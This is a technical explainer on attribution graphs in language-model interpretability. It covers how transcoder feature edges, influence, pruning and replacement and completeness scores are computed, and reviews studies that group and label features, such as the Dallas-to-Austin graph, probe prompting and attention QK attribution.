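Each node in the graph belongs to one token position, so a feature that is active at three positions has three nodes. Edges start at input tokens, features and errors, and end at features and outputs. Nothing in the copy explains where an error came from, so error nodes have no incoming edges, and a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

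The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s → t) is the amount that one unit of source activation adds to the target's pre-activation, the input to its activation function.

The formula extends one that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derived for per-layer transcoders (PLTs) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In the simplest case, both features are at the same token position and the source's contribution stays in the residual stream until the target reads it. The virtual weight is then the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (3, −1), the virtual weight is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and a source activation of 5 gives an edge weight of 5 × 1 = 5.

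In this simple case, the virtual weight depends only on trained weights, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues saw this separation as the main advantage of transcoders over SAEs. If an MLP lies between two SAE features, the effect of one on the other passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons and must be recomputed for each input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one input, but not know whether English surnames would do the same.

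The fixed part can be informative without any input text. Dunefsky and colleagues computed the dot product of a feature's encoder in GPT2-Small's first layer with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

A source feature at an earlier position can also contribute to the target through an attention head, which multiplies the source's decoder vector by a matrix and scales the result by the attention weight. For example, if the transformed decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with the target's encoder vector and the attention weight is 0.5, this route adds 1 to the virtual weight. The full virtual weight is the sum over all such routes, including those through several heads in a row. Because attention weights differ between prompts, a virtual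 weight that includes these routes is valid only for the prompt in question. For a CLT, the sum also covers each layer the source writes to before the target reads.

Routes that pass through another feature don't count towards the edge. They appear in the graph as separate paths with several edges.

Multiplying each virtual weight by the source feature's activation removes every source that was inactive on the prompt. This matters because millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that never fire together can have a large virtual weight by accident, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. When they examined the virtual weights alone for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

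To compute a target's incoming edges, the software starts from the target's encoder vector and runs a backward pass through the frozen network. This gives the target's sensitivity to anything written at each earlier layer and position. The software then takes the dot product of these sensitivities with the source vectors to get all the incoming edges at once. Hanna and colleagues explain that some earlier researchers removed active features one at a time and reran the model for each, which was slow, while others estimated the effects with gradients, which was faster but gave poorer results. Because the nonlinearities are frozen, the backward pass gives the exact direct effect, though only for the local replacement model.

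An output token is traced in the same way as a feature, with the token's logit as the target. By default, circuit-tracer uses the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95 per cent of the probability. The graph therefore has only one or two outputs when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. Users can also trace back from a combination of logits, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". This could work better for the cabinet prompt, because the subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

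### A graph small enough to check by hand

Real graphs are far too large to compute on paper, but an invented one shows how the numbers fit together. It has two input tokens, "keys" and "cabinet", and one output, "are". The three features are:

- P, a plural-noun feature at "keys", with an activation of 5
- S, a singular-noun feature at "cabinet", with an activation of 2
- V, a later feature at "cabinet" that promotes plural verbs, with an activation of 4

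There is also one error node, E, at the position of "keys" and in the same layer as P.

| Edge | Activation × virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" → P | – | 5 | 1.0 |
| "cabinet" → S | – | 2 | 1.0 |
| P → V | 5 × 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| S → V | 2 × (−1.5) | −3 | 0.3 |
| E → V | – | 2 | 0.2 |
| V → "are" | 4 × 1.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| P → "are" | 5 × 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
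| S → "are" | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 | 0.1 |
| E → "are" | – | 2 | 0.2 |

Tokens and errors have no activation to multiply by, so their edges are computed directly from their vectors. The edges into V add up to 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, which is V's activation. The edges into every active feature add up to its activation in the same way, leaving aside constant offsets, because everything between one feature and the next is now linear.

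The last column ignores signs. The inputs to V have sizes 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so P supplies half of V's input. These shares are the basis for the influence of each node on the output. To find a node's influence, multiply the shares along each path from that node to "are", then add up the paths. P has a direct path worth 0.1 and a path through V worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so its influence is 0.4. The others are:

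- V: 0.6
- "keys": 0.4, all of it through P
- E: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32
- S: 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.28
- "cabinet": 0.28, all of it through S

In a real graph, the software puts the shares in a matrix A, with targets as rows and sources as columns. The entries of A cover paths of one step, those of A² cover paths of two steps, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph has several outputs, a node's influence is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities.

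Because the shares ignore signs, S gets an influence of 0.28 on "are" even though both of its edges push against that word. Influence measures how involved a node is, and the signed edges show in which direction. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero before computing the shares. In the example, S and "cabinet" would then have no influence.

### Pruning nodes and edges

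The software ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined share of the total stays within a threshold. The influences in the example add up to 2.28. The top four nodes, V, P, "keys" and E, account for 1.72 of that, or 75 per cent. Adding S would raise the share to 88 per cent, so at a threshold of 0.8 the software removes S and "cabinet".

The software then prunes the edges. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, or by the target's probability if the target is an output. With S and "cabinet" removed, it first recalculates the shares for the six remaining edges. The five highest-scoring edges account for just over 95 per cent of the total score, so an edge threshold of 0.95 removes the weakest edge, P → "are".

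The pruned graph is a chain from "keys" to P to V to "are", with E feeding into both V and "are". It gives a simple account of how a plural subject leads to a plural verb, but it omits the singular noun that was pushing toward a singular verb. An example with only six candidate nodes exaggerates this effect. In a graph with thousands, the discarded influence is normally spread over many weak nodes.

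The thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges come from Hanna and colleagues' example code for circuit-tracer. Ameisen and colleagues used about 0.8 and 0.98, and an edge threshold of 0.98 would have kept the direct edge from P to "are". They describe their thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths and a readable graph.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. With the default settings in the original paper, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, which can still leave hundreds of nodes. The authors show how the threshold matters for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

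| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the completeness score (explained below) by 0.17 but gives the analyst more than four times as many nodes to interpret. Either choice is valid, but a reader who sees a graph of 27 nodes should know that the same computation could have been drawn with 236.

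Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence is a sensible basis for pruning. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the original model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports ranking nodes by influence on average, but a node with low influence could still matter on a particular prompt.

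For long prompts, the software can also avoid computing much of the graph. It starts at the output, repeatedly computes the incoming edges of the most influential nodes found so far, and stops after a set number of nodes. It counts each feature as an error until it has computed that feature's incoming edges.

Researchers can get a small graph by pruning or by training transcoders with fewer active features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in the 2025 joint report by Anthropic, Decode and three other groups, and got the best results by combining them. They recommend training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to that size.

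### The replacement score and the completeness score

Both scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features and tokens rather than errors.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at input tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. In the unpruned example, the tokens contribute 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68 and the error node contributes 0.32, so the score is 0.68. The score is also the probability that a random walk backwards from "are" ends at a token, if the walk follows each incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share.

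The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from errors. The average covers every node with inputs and is weighted by each node's influence, with the output given a weight of 1.

| Node | Share of input not from errors | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| V | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| P | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| S | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
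| Total | | 2.28 | 1.96 |

The completeness score is 1.96 / 2.28, or 0.86. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts each well-explained step, even if the path later reaches an error node. The replacement score counts only paths that go all the way back to the prompt.

Scores for pruned graphs must still include the influence of removed features. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's outgoing effects to the error node at the same layer and position. If S becomes part of the error at "cabinet", errors account for 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60 of the influence on "are", and the replacement score falls from 0.68 to 0.40. The completeness score falls from 0.86 to 0.70. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says whether the graph was pruned, and how heavily.

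This rule can make a pruned graph look better explained than the full one. Suppose E had been at "cabinet" instead of "keys". Removing S would then add its −3 to the +2 that E contributes to V, leaving −1, and its −1 to the +2 that E contributes to "are", leaving +1. The software takes absolute values only after this step, so the contributions from S and E would partly cancel, and the replacement score would rise to 0.75. It's unclear how often such cancellation matters in real graphs.

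The scores also don't depend on labels, so both would stay the same if an analyst relabelled P as "words about locks". They don't measure how readable a graph is, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph built from all the neurons in the original MLPs would have a replacement score of 1, because there would be no error for error nodes to represent. Such a graph would be hard to read, so a replacement score is only meaningful alongside the number of active features used to achieve it.

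### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for two graphs on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT and the set of PLTs each had ten million features.

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a typical node is about equally well explained in both graphs. The gap in the replacement scores comes mostly from path length, because each step can introduce an error. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. If each step avoids errors 80 per cent of the time, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them with probability 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. With 78 per cent and 3.7 steps, the probability is about 0.40. These estimates are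 close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, but the check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

CLT graphs have shorter paths than PLT graphs because one cross-layer feature can replace a series of features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace all of them. The analyst therefore has much less repetitive labelling to do, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the path.

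But the original model might have passed the information in seven steps. The PLT graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the CLT is unfaithful to it. A shorter path raises the replacement score whether or not the shortcut exists in the original model.

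Shabalin and Piotrowski found some evidence for this concern in two open-source CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less closely it matched any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the model and layer). They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original computation. They rightly call this evidence preliminary. Both CLTs were narrow, and a feature that matches no single neuron could still describe something real, such as a computation spread over several layers.

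CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues found this on GPT-2, using 260 prompts and transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and got a similar result on Llama 3.2 1B. They describe the PLTs as "not dramatically worse".

CLTs also take more compute to train per feature because they have extra decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, for a CLT with two million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with five million features on the 9B version. With equal training compute, they still found that CLTs matched PLTs on some measures and beat them on others.

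Several groups have looked for a design that needs less compute but has the same benefits. One is the skip transcoder, a PLT with an extra linear connection from its input to its output. For GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary PLTs but mostly had lower replacement scores, probably because the extra connection also carries forward errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error counts everything that passes through the connection as part of the reconstruction, while the replacement score counts only the part that came from earlier features. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had a small overall advantage over ordinary PLTs, but a smaller one than CLTs had.

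### Does a better score mean a closer match to the model?

The replacement score is higher when error nodes supply less of the local model's output, which matches the original model's output exactly by construction. To test how well the transcoders reproduce the original's outputs without the error nodes, researchers remove those nodes, run the plain replacement model and compare its predictions with the original's. They can count how often the top token agrees, or use the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Perfect transcoders would do well on both the replacement score and this test, but a high replacement score does not guarantee that the plain replacement model's predictions will match the original's closely.

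Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions. They trained a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders a little further, this time to match both each MLP's output and the model's output. They expected the reconstructions to then keep more of what matters for the computation, which would reduce the role of the error nodes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0.33 | 0.20 |
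| Unexplained variance in MLP outputs | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

Divergence from the original model's outputs fell by 39 per cent, but the replacement score also fell slightly, by 0.018. This is one experiment on a small model, and the researchers think a different balance between the two training goals might have avoided the drop in the score. Still, the score should have risen noticeably if it tracked output match at all closely.

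Shabalin and Piotrowski draw the same distinction. They group the replacement score with measures of reconstruction, and treat KL divergence and top-token agreement as measures of whether a replacement can substitute for the whole model. They compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and passes the result through one extra trained matrix. In several models, the neuron version had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Graphs made with the neuron version had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders when between 10 and 100 features were active per token.

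They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the extra matrix was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Without the matrix, the neuron version did badly on both measures. Still, the result shows that a replacement can match the model's output fairly well and leave a larger share of its graph to error nodes.

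Published scores are also hard to compare. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and report a replacement score of about 0.8, a completeness score of about 0.95, and 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in MLP outputs explained. Their example graph, for the GPT-2 prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The reported replacement and completeness scores are well above the 0.61 and 0.80 from Anthropic's 18-layer model, but the models, prompts and dictionaries all differ, so the gap doesn't show that the newer CLTs are better. A short prompt about opposites may be easier to trace than a sentence from a patent document.

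Draye and colleagues tried to avoid the mismatch by training transcoders directly on the replacement score. The results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error as a proxy.

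## Which parts of a shared graph are measured and which are chosen by the analyst?

Gemma-2-2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues use an attribution graph of this prompt to argue that the model first identifies the state and then recalls its capital. In the graph, a group of features labelled "Texas" stands between "Dallas" and "Austin". Software calculated how strongly these features affect one another and the output. A person picked them out of a much larger graph, grouped them and labelled the group "Texas".

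### The four panes of the viewer

Circuit-tracer displays graphs in a viewer with four panes:

- Pane A shows the whole pruned graph. The user can click on any node and adjust how many nodes are visible.
- Pane B lists the nodes that most affect the selected node, and the nodes it most affects.
- Pane C shows the selected feature's dashboard, with a place to type a label.
- Pane D shows the subgraph, a small diagram of the nodes the user has pinned. Here the user can gather nodes into supernodes and name them.

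The diagram in a published paper usually looks like pane D, which contains only what the analyst kept. To check the analyst's work, readers have to open the graph and look at panes A to C. On Neuronpedia, features also come with labels written by a language model, which the analyst can accept or replace. The local version of circuit-tracer doesn't supply these labels.

### What the link contains

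Hanna and colleagues link to the Dallas graph on Neuronpedia, and the URL contains the analyst's work in plain text. It includes the graph's name (gemma-fact-dallas-austin), a pruning threshold of 0.6, a density threshold of 1, a list of 26 pinned nodes and a list of five supernodes. The density threshold probably hides features that fire on more than a given share of tokens, so a value of 1 would hide nothing.

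Each node has a code that gives its layer, feature and position, so 20_15589_9 is feature 15589 in layer 20 at position 9. Position 0 is a marker that opens the text, which puts "capital" at position 4, "state" at 7, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10. Codes that start with E represent input tokens. One code starts with 27, which can't be a layer because Gemma-2-2B has only 26, so that node must be the output token.

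The 26 pins are therefore 22 feature nodes, three input tokens and one output. The analyst put 19 of the feature nodes into groups:

| Label | Nodes | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | 2 | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

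The other three feature nodes are all at "is" and have no group. One is feature 15589 in layer 20, which also has a node at "Dallas" in the "Texas" group. The analyst may have had a good reason to separate the two nodes, since a feature can play different roles at different positions, but the link has no place to record it. In the paper's other worked example, a graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", two features also appear at two positions each, but both nodes of each feature are in the same group.

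The label "capital cities / say a capital city" combines a claim about what the features represent with a claim about what they make the model say. The Spanish graph has a similar double label, "Spanish / non-English text". When Hanna and colleagues set the features with this label to −2 times their original values during generation, the model switched from Spanish to English. This is evidence that the features affect the output language, but it doesn't help to choose between the two halves of the label, because suppressing either kind of feature could push the model towards English. Checking whether the features are active on a French prompt would be more informative.

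The link is a good record of what the analyst selected, and a program can read its node codes and use them in an intervention. But the link doesn't include the nodes the analyst considered and rejected, the passages the analyst read, or the transcoder set used to build the graph.

### Computed, default or chosen by hand

| Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Prompt, model and transcoder set | Chosen by hand |
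| Feature activations, edge weights and node influence | Computed |
| Output tokens to trace from | Default, which users can change |
| Pruning threshold | Default, which users can change |
| Passages and promoted tokens on each dashboard | Computed, with default settings for the passages |
| Pinned nodes | Chosen by hand |
| Supernodes and their labels | Chosen by hand |
| Weighted arrows in the subgraph | Computed, for nodes and groups chosen by hand |
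| Features, strengths and layers for an intervention | Chosen by hand |
| Output probabilities after an intervention | Computed |

The computed elements still depend on the chosen transcoder set, and the defaults are easy to change. The link for the Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6, and the link for the Spanish graph sets it to 0.7. Someone presumably chose these values to make the graphs easier to read, which is reasonable, but both graphs show fewer nodes than they would at the 0.8 in the library's example code.

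### The Texas and California intervention

To test the "Texas" group, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching "California" group. They then reran the Dallas prompt, multiplying the activations of the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original value. The original value must be the one from the Oakland prompt, at least for features that are inactive on the Dallas prompt, since multiplying zero by 10 would do nothing. They limited the intervention to layers 16 to 21, a range they considered late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

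| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The top answer changed from the capital of Texas to the capital of California, while the probabilities of "not" and "the" barely moved. This suggests the edit changed which state the model was using rather than simply disrupting the model. It's good evidence for the groups as wholes, but it doesn't show that every feature in the "Texas" group belongs there, because the researchers changed them all together.

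The published account words the prompt in two different ways. In the text it is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the probability chart is headed "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The pinned nodes match the wording in the text. With the chart's wording, position 4 would be "state" and position 9 would be "capital", so the group labels would make no sense. The link therefore shows that the graph describes the prompt in the text, but it doesn't show which prompt produced the probabilities 0.441 and 0.303.

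The other problem concerns the transcoders. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2.5 million features. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lists this CLT on Neuronpedia with about 98,000 features per layer, but the highest feature index in the link is 15,589. Feature indices have no natural order, so only about one in six features from the large CLT should have an index below 16,384. If the 21 different features in the link came from that CLT, the chance that all of them would have an index below 16,384 is less than one in a quadrillion.

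The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists two other transcoder sets for Gemma-2-2B: the per-layer set (PLTs) from Gemma Scope and a smaller CLT with 426,000 features. Both have about 16,000 features per layer, so the indices alone can't distinguish them. But the graph that Hanna and colleagues link to appears on Neuronpedia under the Gemma Scope set. When Anthropic released the library, it also described its Gemma graphs as based on Gemma Scope.

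The linked graph therefore almost certainly uses PLTs, while the text describes an intervention on features from a CLT. If both are right, the six "Texas" nodes in the link are not the features the researchers multiplied by −4. The main finding could easily still hold, and finding a "Texas" group with two different dictionaries would be more convincing than finding one with a single dictionary. But a reader who follows the link to see which features the researchers tested would probably see the wrong ones.

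### Grouping features with probe prompts

Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual" and see this as an obstacle to studying many graphs at once. An experienced analyst reportedly needs about two hours for one prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, try to replace the manual work with fixed rules.

Their software starts from a graph and asks a language model to write four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". It measures each feature's activation on these prompts and assigns the feature one of four roles:

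- a dictionary feature peaks on the same word every time
- a concept feature peaks on several related words
- a relationship feature is active across much of the prompt
- a "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", close to the word it seems to promote

Features with the same role and the same name then form a supernode.

One feature in layer 20 shows why using several prompts helps. It fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which on its own might suggest that the feature detects that word. On the probes it also fires on "the" and "as", and "capital" comes next at each of these positions. The software therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

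The rules still contain human choices. For example, a feature counts as a dictionary feature if it peaks on the same token in at least 80 per cent of probes, and only features in layer 7 or later can have the "say X" role. Birardi and Paulo tuned these cut-offs by hand on a few pilot graphs, then applied them unchanged to every later graph. Moving each of the four main cut-offs by 10 per cent changed the roles of at most 1.5 per cent of features. The number of roles is less certain, since clustering methods that set the number of groups automatically produced between eight and thirteen.

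For the Dallas prompt, the software sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The hand-made graph had 22 feature nodes, 19 of which were in groups. The automatic subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made one. These scores count features outside the subgraph as errors, so a subgraph with about twenty times as many features would normally score higher regardless of how good its groups were.

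Birardi and Paulo therefore added a causal test. They suppressed the features labelled for one state, amplified those labelled for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, they compared several ways of choosing which features to amplify:

| Features amplified for Texas | Successful swaps out of 49 | Average number of features |
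|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 97 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4 |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |

The human analyst did almost as well as the software with far fewer features. Since the hand-made graph seems to use PLTs and the experiment used the large CLT, this comparison depends on how Birardi and Paulo transferred features from one dictionary to the other. The 38 successes suggest that the transfer worked, because arbitrary features almost never redirected the model.

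The comparison with influential features favours the labelled methods. For each swap, they could try seven combinations of groups (city, state, capital, or any mixture of these) and keep the best, while the influence ranking supplied only one set. An earlier version of the experiment applied the automatic labels to sets of 21 to 200 influential features, which allowed the same seven tries. These sets succeeded for 63 to 82 per cent of the states. The extra tries can't fully explain the labelled methods' success, though, because the shuffled labels also had seven tries and never succeeded.

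The same test gave mixed results on three other kinds of question. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps. "Fixed" means the researchers changed all three kinds of group at one strength, and "best" means they kept the best result from several combinations or strengths.

| Questions | Swaps | Labelled groups, fixed | Labelled groups, best | Random features, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
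| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First names of painters | 90 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups. On state capitals, the random sets' reported success rate was 4.6 per cent at the fixed strength and 0.7 per cent after the search. One of these figures looks wrong, because keeping the best of several tries should never lower a success rate if the scoring stays the same. The labelled groups did far better than either figure.

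A success rate also depends heavily on which groups the researcher chooses to change. For books, changing the title and author groups worked in 67 per cent of swaps at the fixed strength. Changing the character group as well cut this to 6 per cent, although that group's label could be accurate.

The random sets also help in judging the Texas and California intervention. At the fixed strength, they removed the original answer in 74 to 88 per cent of runs, depending on the type of question, but hardly ever produced the intended new one. So the fall of "Austin" is weak evidence for the "Texas" label, because suppressing many other sets of features might also have caused it. The rise of "Sacramento" is much less likely to have happened by chance.

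All these tests used one model and questions that need two steps of factual recall. The software failed on a French prompt during development until Birardi and Paulo added French function words to its list.

### Grouping by causes and effects

The probe-prompt method still relies mostly on where a feature fires. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can miss the feature's role, because the cause of an activation may be many tokens earlier and its effect many tokens later. For each unit on each prompt, the paper's software calculates the share of the unit's activation that comes from each input token and the unit's contribution to each candidate output. The paper applies the method to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B rather than transcoder features, but it could work with either.

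Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. The software measures similarity from −1 to 1, sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either value is low. If the similarity is 0.9 for inputs and 0.3 for outputs, the result is

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45

while an ordinary average would be 0.6. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get zero. The software averages these values over many prompts and then clusters the neurons.

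When Arora and colleagues clustered neurons for questions about state capitals, almost no pairs in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. Three standard clustering methods put such pairs together in 10 to 23 per cent of cases. The comparison favours their method, which they designed to avoid grouping neurons with opposite effects. They chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for the capitals questions and 20 for a set of prompts about medication.

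A language model then describes each cluster, and simulation scoring rates the description. Arora and colleagues had an expert and the language model describe the same eight groups, which researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question. Both saw the same examples. For inputs, the average score was 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the language model. For outputs, it was 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the language model.

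The researchers kept the best of 20 language-model descriptions for each group, which makes the output result less impressive than it seems. The judge was also a language model, which might use machine-written descriptions more easily. Still, the expert did not clearly score higher on either measure, so hand-written labels are not an obvious gold standard.

Some of the automatic labels also fit the results of interventions. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. When the researchers set the cluster "capital city first token" to zero, the top answer became "Texas", as if the model still identified the state but not its capital. Setting "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most other clusters had little effect.

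A cluster of neurons from the medication prompts fits its labels less well. The model gave harmful advice about leftover pills in 28 per cent of its responses to one prompt. Setting the cluster's 51 neurons to zero reduced this to none. Arora and colleagues call the cluster "urgent medication reminders" in their table of results and "medical pronouns" in the text, but they think it probably handles instruction-following in general.

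Other clusters also have two names. In the study of capitals, cluster 3 is labelled "not[western southern capitals]" in one table and "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]" in another, and cluster 14 is labelled both "Huntington state names" and "West North". The summarising model may have run twice or seen different examples each time, but in either case, using a model instead of a human analyst did not produce one stable label per cluster.

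### Would two analysts draw the same graph?

None of these three papers reports how closely two people agree when they annotate the same graph independently. The hand-made Dallas graph is one Neuronpedia user's work, and a single expert wrote the human descriptions for Arora and colleagues. There is some reason to expect disagreement, because when Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in lists of sentences, some saw far more than others, and building a graph involves many such judgements.

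The hand-made and automatic groups differ greatly in size, but they redirected the model to Austin about equally well, so a successful intervention doesn't show which grouping is right. An analyst who had pinned a third set of features might also have succeeded.

Agreement between analysts would be fairly easy to measure. Several analysts could start from the same unlabelled graph, and a short program could compare their choices, since each link lists the pinned nodes and groups as text. If two analysts each pinned 22 nodes and had 11 in common, they would share 11 of the 33 nodes that either had pinned, or a third. Labels would be harder to compare. One analyst might write "Texas" where another writes "Dallas", and someone would have to check whether the features also fire on a prompt about Houston.

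## What does an attribution graph leave out?

An attribution graph leaves out some of the model's computation, so two analysts could agree on every label in the Dallas graph and still miss part of how Gemma reached "Austin". The method holds attention fixed, starts from answers the model already favours, and covers a single prompt. Its features come from dictionaries whose training doesn't preserve the geometry of the model's representations. Error nodes stand in for a further share of the computation without explaining it. Published graphs are also mostly ones that somebody managed to understand.

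### Why the model attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge runs from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output. So the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt, as most readers would have guessed, but the graph doesn't show why it copied from that token rather than another.

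Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head has two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit sets how strongly the head attends to each position, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what information the head moves from that position. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their graphs include the OV circuits but leave out the QK circuits, because they freeze the attention weights.

An attribution graph can make an important word look irrelevant. In one example from "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models", the model completes the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. The paper suggests that "National" may mainly affect where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

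According to *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the omission makes a graph useless for many prompts. The paper gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph has a direct edge from the token "B" to the answer "B", and it could look much the same if the model had picked B for a bad reason.

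Their extension uses the fact that a head's attention score is a dot product. One vector comes from the position doing the attending (the query) and the other from the position it might attend to (the key). If a sparse autoencoder splits both positions into features, the score splits into one contribution for each pair of features:

contribution = query feature's activation × key feature's activation × a weight for the pair

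The weight comes from the head's trained parameters and the two feature directions. Here is an invented example for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", with activations in brackets:

| | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key: "first name" (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 | 4 |
| Query: "expects a name" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
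| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Half of this score comes from "Sally" being the name of an aunt, and half from it being a name. Constant offsets and reconstruction errors also contribute to real scores.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar mixture in Haiku. The relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only within the QK circuits of the most involved heads, between 3 and 10 per cent of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

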